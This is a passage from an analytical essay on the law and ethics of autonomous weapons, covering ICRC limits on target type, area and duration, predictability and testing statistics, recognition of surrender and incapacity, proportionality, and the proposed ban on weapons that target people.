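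A military planner can object that the ICRC's rule excludes targets that the law allows armies to attack. An army may move its ammunition in requisitioned delivery vans, and each van that arrives may lead to deaths on the other side. The rule might also encourage armies to use more civilian vehicles, if they knew that the enemy's autonomous weapons had to ignore them. It would most disadvantage a force whose radio links the enemy has jammed, because that force would have fewer other ways to attack the vans.

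This objection is serious, but it applies to fewer targets than it first seems to. Forces could still attack the vans with a remotely piloted drone or with artillery directed by an observer. The hotel and the bridge stay where they are, so a person can choose one of them and send a guided missile to its coordinates without delegating the choice. Under the rule, forces would mostly lose the chance to hunt for civilian types of vehicle that nobody can watch, which are also the targets whose status an autonomous weapon is least able to check.

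Boulanin and colleagues leave some room for a less strict rule when the user controls the target's surroundings in real time. She might then be able to rely on her assumptions about a target that is not military by nature. For example, an army might have closed a road to civilians and be watching both ends with drones. A van on that road would be a much better target than the same van in a town. But this exception depends on the closure working, and the commander who wants to strike would judge whether it does. For general use, the ICRC's rule is probably safer because other people can more easily check whether a commander has followed it.

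Even under the ICRC's rule, the user has much to consider. An armoured personnel carrier may be full of wounded soldiers, and a tank that its crew abandoned a week ago may no longer offer any military advantage. A limit on target type also does not protect bystanders, such as mechanics beside a radar.

### Where limits fail

A limit can stay in force after the situation it was based on has changed. If refugees drive 200 cars through the remote valley, the weapon from the calculation above encounters a thousand times as many civilian vehicles as its user planned for. The expected number of wrongful attacks rises from 0.002 to 2, although the weapon's settings are the same and its software works as before. Boulanin and colleagues therefore ask how predictable the surroundings are and whether the user can observe and control them while the weapon is active. An officer who sees the cars coming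 may still be able to recall the weapon. If she has no communication link to it, only the time limit can end the danger, and ninety minutes may be too long.

Retreat causes a different problem, because the weapon's area stays in place while the front line moves. A commander may have chosen a stretch of road because only enemy vehicles used it. If the enemy falls back in the next few hours, the commander's own troops may drive down that road, perhaps in captured vehicles that still match the target profile, and families returning home may follow them. If the commander's side retreats instead, it may no longer be able to watch the area or keep civilians out.

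*Amended Protocol II* generally requires an army to keep hand-laid anti-personnel mines inside a marked and fenced area that its personnel monitor, unless the mines self-destruct and self-deactivate. The protocol releases the army from this duty if enemy action forces it out and makes compliance impossible. The area is then left unguarded just as it changes hands. UNODA explains that whoever controls the territory becomes responsible for clearing it, but they may not know where the mines are. The *MOTAPM Meeting Report* (2016) from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining adds that non-state armed groups are less likely than state forces to record where they have laid mines other than anti-personnel ones. A self-destruct timer is more dependable in this respect because it works without anyone staying behind.

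Users can also widen the limits. An officer who finds no radars in two square kilometres may be tempted to search twenty. She may only have to type in a different number, but if traffic is equally dense throughout, the expected number of wrongful attacks becomes ten times as high. The GGE on LAWS text tells states to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. That rules out a machine that expands its own search area, but leaves open how far a person may expand it during a battle and whether a superior or a lawyer has to agree first.

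The history of submarine warfare suggests that the temptation can affect whole governments. In *Navigating the Minefield*, Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, describes how warships at the start of the First World War were supposed to stop and search merchant ships and see to the safety of their crews before sinking them. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, and Britain was blockading Germany. In February 1915 Germany announced that it would treat the seas around Britain and Ireland as a war zone, and its submarines started to sink Allied merchant vessels there without warning. The sinking of the *Lusitania* that May killed more than 1,100 civilians. Germany later held back for a time but resumed the attacks in 1917. Treaties between the wars were meant to restore the old rules, but the United States, which had supported them, then waged unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan.

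People aimed those torpedoes, so the case is about how firmly governments keep to limits, and we can learn little about machines from it. The officer drew a boundary so that she could examine everything inside it, but an area limit can also serve the opposite purpose, as when Germany drew one so that its crews could stop examining individual ships. A commander who declares a district closed to civilians and then lets a weapon attack every truck in it may be doing what Germany did, especially if the people who live there never heard the announcement or had nowhere to go.

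Bell concludes that vague principles are not enough, and he would allow autonomous attacks without communications only under strict conditions that people have programmed beforehand. Conditions in software are better than a general promise of restraint, but someone with the right access can alter them. Physical limits are harder to change under pressure. A drone with fuel for ninety minutes cannot search all night, and one with a single small warhead cannot destroy a convoy. Armies give up some flexibility when they buy such weapons. Many will prefer a drone that can fly for ten hours and a regulation that limits its use to ninety minutes, which leaves civilians dependent on officers obeying the regulation. The ICRC already sees armed forces becoming interested in a broader range of targets and situations of use.

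## Predictability in the place of use

Because of the limits on area and time, the officer in the valley knows which ground she has to study before launch. She also has to know what her loitering munition will do there. Suppose it dived on the right model of radar in every trial on the test range. It is then reliable, meaning that it consistently performs its intended function under stated conditions. But the enemy has put a cheap transmitter on a farmhouse roof to copy the radar's signal. The munition dives on the transmitter and kills the family inside the house. Nothing malfunctioned, but the officer did not foresee this effect, so the munition was not predictable for her in that valley.

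A crude weapon can be unreliable but predictable. A mortar might scatter its shells up to 200 metres from the aim point, with one shell in ten failing to explode, but a crew who know these figures can still foresee roughly where the harm will fall and keep it away from a village.

Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), separates two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is how well a system maintains the performance it showed in tests or earlier use, including on unfamiliar data. Operational predictability is how well people can anticipate its individual actions. A drone can have high technical predictability but low operational predictability, because its users send it to places they cannot see. Under the British definition of 2018, which Taddeo and Blanchard reprint, an autonomous aircraft's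 overall activity would be predictable, but its individual actions might not be. The ICRC's *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* goes further and calls all autonomous systems unpredictable to a degree, because their environment triggers them.

Some of this uncertainty is harmless. The officer cannot say which radar the drone will hit, but she doesn't need to if every radar in the valley is a lawful target with no civilians near it. She does need to know whether the drone might hit a farmhouse. Operational predictability matters morally when the things a weapon might do differ in whom they would hurt.

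Holland Michel also discusses understandability, or how well people can grasp why a system does what it does. Article 36 argues that users who don't understand a system well enough are also less able to predict what it will do. In the farmhouse example, an officer who knows that the drone homes on a certain pattern of radio pulses can work out that a copy of the pattern would fool it, even if nobody has tested that. The officer couldn't work this out from the drone's hit rate alone.

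Understanding is not always necessary, however. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article in the journal *Ethik und Militär*, points out that nobody can see inside the mind of a combat dog, but armies find them highly reliable. That is fair, but a handler usually knows one dog well and has watched it in many situations, while people using software that arrived last month have no such experience with it.

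### Where surprises come from

Autonomous systems most often surprise people when they are used in an unfamiliar place. Software that learned to recognise tanks from pictures taken in summer may do badly when there is snow on the ground. The Ethik und Militär article mentions snow glare that blinds optical sensors and thick foliage that hides heat signatures, and adds that a sandstorm can make a system unreliable within an hour. UNIDIR (2021) calls failures caused by such data problems "known unknown" failures, because people can know that the software will fail somewhere without knowing where.

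An enemy can also cause failures on purpose. Researchers have shown that someone who studies a trained model can often craft an image or object that the model reliably gets wrong. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, list such attacks among the hazards of autonomous weapons, along with data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the examples from which the software learns. Unlike failures caused by bad weather, these failures aren't random. If an army discovers a paint pattern that makes its tanks look like buses to the weapon, it will paint all its tanks. A ruthless army might try to make a bus look like a tank, since a massacre by the other side's weapon would be useful propaganda.

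Systems that work well alone can behave in ways their users don't expect when they operate near each other. Suppose one drone sets a truck on fire, and the heat attracts a second drone, whose target profile is a hot engine, while people are pulling the driver out. Both drones have matched their profiles correctly, and testers who tried each one separately would have found nothing wrong. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a malfunction can also start a chain of unintended attacks.

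The software may also change after the tests. According to an earlier UNIDIR report quoted by Taddeo and Blanchard, a system that continues to learn while in use "is not the same system it was when deployed or verified for deployment". The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review the legality of new weapons, but reviewers can only examine the version in front of them. The Future of Life Institute's *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* notes that a soldier who has learned to fire one M777 howitzer can fire any other M777, but two autonomous weapons of the same model may have learned different things.

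The philosopher Miller (2025) suggests that a weapon's unpredictability may be low if engineers stop it from learning during a mission. Part of the difficulty remains, because armies will still update the software between missions. An update that helps the weapon recognise a new type of tank may also make it confuse more lorries with tanks, and testers would not know unless they repeated the trials with lorries. Davidovic and Regan (2023), in *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War*, therefore want testing to continue for a weapon's whole life. They also want armies to introduce such weapons gradually, within clearly defined operational envelopes (the conditions in which people may use them).

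### A good score and a bad outcome

Even accurate test results can mislead someone who doesn't know which vehicles are in the area. For example, a weapon might encounter 10 enemy tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, each of them once. It detects 95 per cent of tanks, mistakes 1 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and has enough ammunition to attack everything that matches its target profile.

- tanks attacked: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
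- civilian vehicles attacked: 990 × 0.01 = 9.9

More than half of its attacks hit civilians, although both percentages look good. The reason is that civilian vehicles outnumber tanks by 99 to 1, so a small share of them is as many vehicles as nearly all of the tanks. With the same software and a different mix of vehicles, the result changes completely:

| Vehicles in the area | Tanks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
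|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tanks, 500 civilian | 475 | 5 | about 1% |
| 100 tanks, 900 civilian | 95 | 9 | about 9% |
| 10 tanks, 990 civilian | 9.5 | 9.9 | about 51% |

A manufacturer might well test the software on equal numbers of tanks and civilian vehicles, as in the first row. It would classify 97 per cent of them correctly. On the road with 10 tanks it would classify about 99 per cent correctly, even though it does far worse there. Software that never recognised a tank would also score 99 per cent on that road. Overall accuracy is therefore nearly useless for deciding whether to launch. The user needs the rate at which the weapon mistakes civilian vehicles for targets, and an estimate of how many tanks and civilian vehicles there will be.

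If the army wanted no more than one attack in twenty to hit a civilian vehicle on that road, the software could mistake only about 1 civilian vehicle in 2,000 for a target, instead of 1 in 100. Someone would then have to show that the software meets that limit.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose testers drive civilian vehicles past the weapon 300 times and it attacks none of them. A weapon that wrongly attacks 1 vehicle in 100 could also get through 300 trials by luck, so the result doesn't show that the weapon never makes this mistake. The chance that such a weapon spares any one vehicle is 0.99, so the chance that it spares all 300 is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. Testers who are willing to be misled one time in twenty can conclude only that the true rate is probably below about 1 per cent.

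According to statisticians' rule of three, after *n* trials without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 3 divided by *n*. Supporting a limit of 1 wrongful attack in 10,000 trials therefore requires about 30,000 trials without one. If one occurs, testers need about 47,000 trials in all to support the same limit.

| Highest acceptable rate of wrongful attack | Trials needed, with no failures |
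|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 250,000 | 750,000 |

The second row is the standard for the road with 10 tanks. Based on the earlier figures for comparing search areas, the last row is the rate at which a weapon searching a busy district for military trucks would be as safe as one searching a remote valley. A test range running 50 trials a day would need 600 days for the 30,000 trials and about 41 years for the 750,000. Simulation is much faster, but it tests the weapon against a programmer's model of real conditions, such as a delivery van in the rain.

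All of these figures assume that the trials are representative, which is the hardest condition to meet. The vehicles, weather, roads and behaviour in the trials have to occur about as often as they will where the army uses the weapon. If testers drive the same three vans past the weapon a hundred times each on a dry afternoon, they have 300 trials but have learned little about how it will respond to a fire engine at night. A type of vehicle that makes up one in a thousand on the real road may never appear in 300 trials, and the software may get it wrong every time.

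Testers also do not know where the next war will be. They can collect pictures of a country's roads, but war changes what is on them. People strap mattresses to their cars to flee, farmers weld plates on to their tractors, and volunteers paint pick-ups green. The enemy also makes changes deliberately. If he looks for inputs that fool the weapon, the old error rate no longer predicts how often it will fail, because he will keep producing the cases in which it does. Testers can hire people to attack the system in this way and fix the weaknesses they find, but they cannot measure how many more a cleverer enemy may find later.

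The ICRC supports testing in "realistic and variable operational environments", which the draft report of the Geneva expert group required in July 2026. Varied trials resemble more of the places where an army might fight, and they can reveal conditions in which the weapon performs badly, so that commanders know when not to use it.

### Recognition away from the training ground

Armed forces publish little data on how much performance drops in unfamiliar conditions. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, and that Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in snow.

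These figures are two years old, and newer software may do much better. They also concern a decision-support system, and they measure how often it recognised tanks rather than how often it mistook a car for a tank, which is the error that could endanger civilians. But if snow can halve the rate of recognition, a commander in a snowy country should not assume that the rate of wrongful matches has stayed the same.

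The more recent reports from Ukraine don't resolve the question, because none of them includes a controlled comparison of familiar and unfamiliar conditions. They also mostly concern drones that follow a vehicle a pilot has selected, which is an easier task than telling a tank from a tractor in a place that wasn't in the software's training data.

A useful test would train the software on some regions and seasons, measure its accuracy in others, and count civilian vehicles mistaken for targets separately from targets missed. Without such results, a claim that the software has become good enough for autonomous attack rests mostly on hit rates, which don't show how often it would pick the wrong target.

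### The argument from due care

Alexander Blanchard and Mariarosaria Taddeo argue that using a weapon whose effects one cannot foresee is wrong because it violates the duty of due care. In the ethics of war, this duty requires soldiers to avoid aiming at civilians and to make a serious effort to reduce the harm their attacks may cause them by accident, even if this requires some sacrifice.

According to this argument, an attacker can reduce a harm only if she has some idea where, when and to whom it may happen. She can delay an attack because a market is open, or choose a smaller bomb because a school is near. If she has no idea how her weapon will behave after launch, she doesn't know which of these steps would help. Launching it anyway exposes civilians to a danger she has made no real attempt to control. On this view she acts wrongly even if nobody is hurt, much as someone who drives through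 a village at night without headlights acts wrongly even if the street is empty.

Miller reaches a similar position through the precautionary principle, which calls for special caution when people know little about the harm a technology may do. He holds that leaders who deploy a weapon they know, or should know, is unpredictable are responsible for the unjust harm that results. Leveringhaus finds that some common objections do not morally distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, but he still considers autonomous weapons problematic at present because they are not predictable enough. The Geneva draft of July 2026 put the idea in legal terms by prohibiting the use of lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also required adequate predictability in how the weapons identify and engage targets, but governments later removed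 that requirement.

The Ethik und Militär article accepts that unreliable weapons endanger civilians but denies that this supports a general ban. Its main example is a rifle that may hardly ever jam in a laboratory, jam sometimes in a forest, and jam often in a sandy desert, where a trained marine who keeps clearing out the sand will get more use from it than a beginner. So the rifle has no general level of reliability. The article argues that the same is true of autonomous weapons, whose reliability also depends on the people who maintain, arm and repair them. Predictability varies with the user too, just as a dog may be easy for its owner to predict but hard for a stranger.

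The article's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which generally homes on the strongest radio source in front of it and cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. The article calls the destruction of a civilian transmitter predictable misbehaviour, because the missile followed its simple rule. The fault lies with whoever fired it into an area where both kinds of transmitter were operating. The answer is to stop firing it in such areas, though it can still be used over an empty sea.

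*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), published in the Texas National Security Review, takes the same position. Its question is whether a system is "predictable enough for a particular mission", and it expects armies to have fewer permissible uses for less predictable systems.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that all autonomous weapons are too unpredictable to use anywhere. It does not really refute the argument from due care, which is an objection to using a weapon without foresight, because an army that acted on the reply would not do that. Blanchard himself, writing with Novelli and others, treats predictability as a spectrum and doubts that real weapons will fall at either end. The two sides disagree mainly about how often users can have the foresight they need.

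The rifle is a poor guide on that question because a soldier notices at once when his rifle jams, and usually nobody dies because of it. When an autonomous weapon mistakes a van for a troop carrier, the user may learn of it only after the explosion, or never. The user's competence helps before launch, but it consists largely of knowing how the weapon behaves in similar places, and for learned software most of that knowledge has to come from trials. If the article is right that reliability depends on place, task and user, a good result from one place is weak evidence about another. An army that goes to war in a new country may then have no usable reliability figures for its weapon there, and due care would require it to keep the weapon away from civilians until it had some. This requirement could rule out most uses on land in the first months of a war, though it isn't a general ban.

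### How much predictability is enough

The simplest standard would be a fixed error rate, like the failure rates that the 1996 mine protocol sets for self-destruct mechanisms. Inspectors could check it and manufacturers could design for it. But the harm caused by a given rate of mistaken identity varies from place to place, unlike a mine's failure to destroy itself on time, which is simple to define. A fixed limit would therefore have to apply to the expected harm of a whole mission in a given place, which no laboratory can certify in advance. According to UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines*, which introduces Holland Michel's study, governments had not made clear how anyone could measure or enforce thresholds of predictability.

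Another standard is parity with existing weapons. The Texas journal's article illustrates it with an enemy command centre in a city. Five to ten civilians usually work in the building, and a few dozen more work in the office block next door. The attacker can destroy the whole building with a precision-guided bomb, or send in a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. The drone will probably kill three to five of the civilians in the building, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The bomb will kill all the civilians in the building and might damage the office block. The article concludes that if the bomb would be lawful, the drone must be too, and that it would be illegal to choose the bomb over the drone.

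An obvious objection is that the drone picks out the cleaner and shoots her, whereas the bomb kills her because she is near something else. According to the article, however, the attacker in both cases is targeting the command centre and knows that some civilians inside will die, and a bomb cannot distinguish between people at all. This reply is persuasive from the cleaner's point of view, since she has a better chance of surviving the drone.

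But the example assumes most of what is in dispute. The attacker already knows that the drone will kill three to five civilians, and the drone stays inside the building. If she knew only that it would kill between zero and forty, because it might follow someone into the office block, the bomb could be the more careful choice. It is not enough for two weapons to kill the same number of people on average if their users understand one weapon's mistakes much less well than the other's. A bomb may go astray, but its blast has a limited range, and armies have decades of records of where bombs land.

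This suggests asking users to foresee the worst outcome. Even if they may not be able to predict what a weapon will do, they can often rule out some outcomes. Blanchard and colleagues note that a machine's hardware and software limit how unpredictable it can be. A drone with one small warhead cannot destroy a street, however badly its software fails, while a drone that scatters bomblets might. They would accept even a highly unpredictable system in some conditions if its effects were negligible. Miller judges whether unpredictability is tolerable on much the same basis, considering how much force the weapon carries, how far it can travel, how good its sensor data are and whether civilians are near. He gives the example of trench warfare in an area that civilians left long ago.

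Taken alone, this standard is too strict, because almost any weapon could cause something terrible, as when an artillery shell lands on a hospital. The standard works better as a way to decide how much testing a use requires. If the army could justify the worst plausible mistake, such as destroying an empty farm building, modest evidence about the error rate may be enough. If the worst plausible mistake is killing a busload of people, the army needs strong evidence that it will be very rare, which on a crowded road can mean tens of thousands of representative trials.

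The quality of the evidence has to count as well as the estimate. Blanchard and colleagues adapt their method for judging risk from reports on climate change. Besides the likelihood and severity of a harm, they assess how robust the evidence is, including how relevant the data are and whether experts agree. Two weapons may both have an estimated rate of 1 wrongful attack in 10,000 encounters. If one estimate comes from 30,000 trials on similar roads and the other from a simulation that the manufacturer wrote, a commander has much better reason to trust the first.

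Miller also considers what is at stake and mentions, with some hesitation, a country fighting for its existence, as Ukraine arguably is. Such a threat may justify accepting more expected harm to civilians than a minor operation would. But it doesn't help the army predict that harm, so it is a weak reason to send an untested weapon down a road full of refugees. It is a better reason to use the same weapon over trenches occupied only by soldiers, where the army can also learn how often the weapon goes wrong.

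## Protections that depend on judgement at the time of attack

A trench with no civilians for miles around can still contain people whom nobody may attack, because shells will wound some of the soldiers in it and others will try to surrender. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), a collection of fictional military situations written for UNIDIR for governments to work through, includes such a case. A brigade has to break through 500 metres of trenches and bunkers in the mountains. Fog drifts over the position, the nearest settlement is hours away, and there may be a small medical post among the fighting troops.

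A brigade could send autonomous weapons ahead to attack the defenders. Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether such a weapon could detect a soldier who is *hors de combat*, and whether it would break off if its target became *hors de combat* during the attack. They don't say whether using the weapons this way would be lawful.

Some protections are easy to program before launch. An officer can enter a hospital's coordinates and forbid strikes within 300 metres, and the weapon then only needs an accurate position. Recruits easily understand the rule against attacking anyone who has surrendered, but an engineer can't program it without first deciding which measurements count as surrender. If no set of measurements is good enough, somebody has to interpret the scene.

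### Fighters and civilians

Armies may attack members of the enemy's armed forces and members of organised armed groups whose continuing role is to fight. They may attack other people only while those people take a direct part in hostilities. A camera can register a rifle, clothing, height and gestures, but the person with the rifle may be a shopkeeper worried about looters. Article 36 argued in 2019 that these features together still don't make the person a lawful target.

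A camera cannot establish which side someone belongs to, if any, or why he is doing what he does. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Video of the theft could look the same whatever his motive, but he remains protected from attack if he wants to sell the weapons for himself, and is a lawful target during the theft if he is taking them to help the enemy.

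A human observer can't see a motive either, but she can ask a patrol what it knows about the man or follow him to see where he takes the weapons. If she is still in doubt, she has to treat him as a civilian. Engineers could give a machine a similar default by having it attack only when its software gives a high score. That would help, but the score measures how closely an image resembles the pictures of fighters the software was trained on, not the probability that this man is a lawful target.

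In another UNIDIR scenario, soldiers detect a group on a forest trail at dusk, moving towards the front and carrying long objects that nobody can identify at that distance. A few villagers live in the forest and move about at irregular times. A weapon with a very strict threshold for attacking would leave the group alone and rarely attack anyone in that forest, while one with a looser threshold might kill people carrying firewood.

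Armies can avoid the problem by selecting targets by location instead. They clear an area of civilians and let the weapon attack anyone still there. Article 36 objects that this reverses the burden of proof. The attacker is supposed to establish that a person is a target, but in a cleared zone a woman who stayed behind with a sick parent would have to show a drone that she isn't one, and it is hard to see how she could.

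In "signature strikes", drone crews attacked groups of men because their behaviour seemed to fit a pattern of terrorist activity, without knowing who they were. Critics complained that the patterns did not match the legal categories and left civilian men of fighting age with less protection than other civilians. People took part in each of those decisions, whereas an autonomous weapon that targets people would rely on similar patterns with nobody to question a particular match.

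### The wounded soldier with a rifle

Sensors can register raised arms, a white cloth or a body on the ground, but they cannot establish that someone intends to surrender or is too badly hurt to fight. The ICRC points out that, in sensor data, a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may look much like one about to lift his rifle and fire. Wounded people also behave in many ways. Some lie unconscious, some thrash about in pain, and some move towards the enemy because they want a doctor.

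Suppose the brigade sets its weapon to attack any human figure carrying a rifle. A shell fragment hits a defender, who falls with the rifle still in his hand. If he can no longer defend himself he is *hors de combat*, provided he doesn't go on fighting or try to escape, and the rifle makes no difference to that. The weapon's camera has much less to go on than this rule requires:

| What the soldier is doing | What the camera registers | May the brigade attack him? |
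|---|---|---|
| Lying down to take aim | A figure on the ground with a rifle | Yes |
| Lying unconscious, his hand round the rifle | A figure on the ground with a rifle | No |
| Wounded, but waiting for a chance to shoot | A figure on the ground with a rifle | Yes |
| Wounded and unable to lift the rifle | A figure on the ground with a rifle | No |

A soldier who came close to a wounded man holding a rifle might notice blood or hear him call for his mother. She could also shout at him to let go of the rifle and see what he does. Engineers can give a machine partial substitutes for this, such as a microphone or a rule to spare anyone who has lain still for thirty seconds. But that rule would also spare a sniper lying in wait, and it would fail to protect a wounded man who keeps moving because of the pain. Changing the required time can make one of these mistakes rarer, but only by making the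 other more common.

The risk also grows as the attack succeeds. Suppose the weapon strikes every armed soldier who can still fight and wrongly strikes 20 per cent of those who cannot. If the brigade launches it before the bombardment, when 38 defenders can fight and 2 are incapacitated, it makes 38 lawful attacks and, on average, 0.4 unlawful ones. After the bombardment, 10 may be able to fight while 30 lie wounded with their rifles beside them or in their hands. The weapon would then make 10 lawful attacks and, on average, 6 unlawful ones.

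Several weapons can also find the same man. If five drones pass over him, each with an independent 20 per cent chance of misjudging his condition and attacking, the chance that at least one attacks is about 67 per cent. If they all run the same software, their mistakes will tend to coincide, so the figure would probably be lower, but a second drone would be very likely to repeat the first one's mistake. The ICRC is especially concerned about swarms and other large-scale use for this reason. It considers that weapons unable to recognise clear surrender or incapacity may violate the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors), depending on how an army uses them.

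A weapon that attacks radar transmitters has a much easier task than one that attacks people. The radio emission it measures is nearly the same thing as the relevant fact, that a military radar is operating there. If the radar's crew want to give up, they can switch it off and walk away, which leaves the weapon with nothing to home in on, but an unconscious man cannot stop matching the profile of an armed person.

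A drone that targets radars could kill someone who is *hors de combat*, such as an operator lying wounded in the cabin, but his injury doesn't change whether the radar is a military objective. When the target is a soldier, whether anyone may attack him depends on his condition.

### Weighing harm before launch

Proportionality seems better suited to judgement in advance, because the law requires a forecast of harm and advantage. A commander who fires a cruise missile at a bridge an hour's flight away already has to make such a forecast. Defenders of autonomous weapons can therefore argue that a commander can make the same judgement before launch and build the result into the weapon's settings.

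Sensors can provide only part of the information needed to judge whether a strike is proportionate. A sensor may be able to count the people within fifty metres of a radar, and an officer can set the drone not to strike if there are more than two. But the sensor cannot establish the military advantage of destroying the radar at that moment. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons that attack radars as part of a larger attack on the enemy's air defences. The attacker may then assess the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Suppose four strikes have already opened the gap that the aircraft needed. Destroying a fifth radar now brings much less advantage, so the deaths of two mechanics beside it may be excessive, even though nothing near the radar has changed.

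States disagree about how broadly an attacker may interpret "the attack as a whole". The ICRC insists that it must be a finite event with defined limits, and that the attacker must assess unrelated strikes separately. Each strike in the larger attack also needs its own assessment of civilian harm. If an officer expects strikes on ten radars to kill ten civilians, an average of one death per radar may sound tolerable even when nine of the radars stand in empty fields and the tenth is next to a house with ten people in it.

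The commander with the cruise missile knows which bridge it will hit and roughly when, so she can find out who crosses it at that hour. The officer with the loitering munition doesn't know which radar her drone will find, but in the valley she can still judge in advance by considering the worst plausible case. If no radar is likely to have more than three mechanics beside it, and destroying any one of the radars would justify the loss of three mechanics, she has made the judgement for every strike. In a city, the worst plausible case may be hitting a crowded bus or damaging a power line that supplies a hospital, and very few targets would justify that. Users can therefore judge in advance where they can limit the harm in the worst case, which is much of the reason the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent.

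Some serious harms are easier to prevent in advance than others. In one UNIDIR scenario, the enemy has parked a mobile anti-aircraft launcher on top of a hydroelectric dam. Maintenance workers are still inside, and several provinces depend on the dam to regulate their water. A camera might recognise the launcher perfectly without showing what a hit would do to the spillway gates. But the dam doesn't move, so a commander can exclude it from the weapon's area and leave any strike there to a human decision. A fixed exclusion like this can't protect the maintenance workers when they drive home.

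### Calling off an attack

The ICRC notes that the duty to take precautions continues after launch. Attackers who learn that they have the wrong target, or that too many civilians would suffer, must stop or pause the attack where they can. A weapon can detect changes that its designers anticipated, such as another vehicle entering its view or a drop in image quality. It may also recognise a protective emblem, though Persi Paoli and colleagues ask whether its developers trained it on the red crescent as well as the red cross.

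An autonomous weapon cannot determine that a fact matters if its designers did not anticipate it. Suppose villagers hang bedsheets from their windows to show that the fighters have left. A person watching the video would wonder what the sheets meant and might delay the strike to find out. If the designers did not anticipate this signal, the software would process the sheets only as pale rectangles.

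In the ICRC's view, neither instructions issued before an attack nor a technical feature such as a self-deactivation timer is enough on its own to meet the user's duty to take precautions. Users should be able to monitor the weapon and deactivate it in time, or else it needs a reliable way to destroy or neutralise itself. If two weapons would achieve the attacker's aim and only one allows a person to intervene, the law may require the attacker to choose that one. Similarly, an army that could feasibly have warned civilians by using another weapon may not be able to excuse the lack of warning by saying that the weapon it chose struck too fast.

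The compendium also has a case in which frequent cancellation would be dangerous. A supply convoy is approaching a bend in a road where enemy infantry are gathering. Civilian cars keep arriving, dust hides parts of the road, and the convoy's side may engage only soldiers whom it has positively identified and who pose an immediate threat. A designer could make the weapon abort whenever a civilian car comes within 100 metres of its target, and unlike a frightened soldier, it would not shoot early. This rule would protect the people in the cars well, but it might leave the convoy with no protection when traffic is heavy, and the infantry could stay close to the cars on purpose. A commander who is losing trucks will be tempted to reduce the distance to 20 metres, and whether she is right to do so depends on what is happening around the bend.

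### The proposed ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations in which autonomous weapons could be used against people without a significant risk of violating the law. In August 2026 it asked governments to prohibit the development and use of weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The wording about presence, proximity or contact closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. According to Al-Monitor (2026), an ICRC representative stressed that the organisation does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. Besides those that target people, it wants to prohibit outright only unpredictable ones.

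The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons that target people mainly because of the danger to civilians and to soldiers who are out of the fight. It also expects that these weapons would spread from armies to police and other security forces, and warns that states and armed groups might acquire or modify them to commit crimes, including terrorist attacks. A militia that wanted to kill all the men in a village could use a weapon that targets people much more easily than a drone that hunts radars. The ICRC also objects on grounds of human dignity, and this objection would apply even if the software never made a mistake.

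Earlier weapons bans treated people and objects differently. Governments banned blinding laser weapons but not lasers used against equipment, and the ban on anti-personnel mines left anti-vehicle mines lawful. The ICRC thinks such bans work best before armies have fielded the weapon, as with blinding lasers in 1995 and certain exploding bullets in 1868. It says armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people. Disputed reports that drones attacked retreating fighters in Libya suggest there may be little time left for an early ban.

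Article 36 supports the prohibition but considers it insufficient, because weapons aimed at objects also kill the people inside them. The prohibition would still allow a weapon to attack a tank whose crew had been trying to surrender for ten minutes. Limits on where and for how long a weapon is used would have to address that case.

### What opponents of the ban can reply

Human soldiers also misread surrender, and a frightened young soldier who cannot see clearly may well shoot a man who has his hands up. The ICRC accepts that these judgements are already complex for people. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk.

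Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest asking, in every scenario, whether an autonomous weapon would comply with the law at least as reliably as a non-autonomous one used for the same effect. In the trench this comparison can favour the autonomous weapon, because the alternative may be artillery, and a shell cannot recognise surrender. A wounded defender would rather face a drone that spares four out of five incapacitated men than a barrage that spares nobody near the blast. If those are the only two choices, banning autonomous weapons could lead to more deaths.

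The comparison holds only while the drone does the same job as the shells. Artillery fires at a position, and an observer who sees white cloths along the trench can have it stopped. A drone that searches for armed individuals can follow the survivors down the mountain after the position has fallen. Human mistakes are also easier to correct. If a soldier ignores a white cloth, the man holding it can throw away his rifle or shout, and another soldier may intervene. An army could announce a fixed surrender signal for machines, such as leaving one's weapon and walking to a marked point. This would probably work much better than relying on software to interpret gestures, but only for people who know the signal and can still walk.

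Before launch, a commander may correctly judge that an attack on the mountain trench will kill no civilians, but she has no way to know which defenders will have surrendered by the time the weapon reaches them. Proportionality concerns harm to bystanders, and there may be none in the trench, so her ability to judge it in advance is a weak argument against the ban.

Opponents can also argue that the law already forbids what the ICRC fears. No army may attack a wounded soldier or deny quarter, and states party to the First Additional Protocol must review new weapons. The ICRC agrees that rigorous reviews should already lead to many of the limits it wants, but replies that states disagree about which limits follow from the existing rules. Reviewing a weapon that targets people also depends on hard questions about how well it recognises surrender in fog, whereas a ban would only require showing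 that its target profile represents people. This simpler test is an advantage, although an army might be able to change a profile from trucks to people with a software update.

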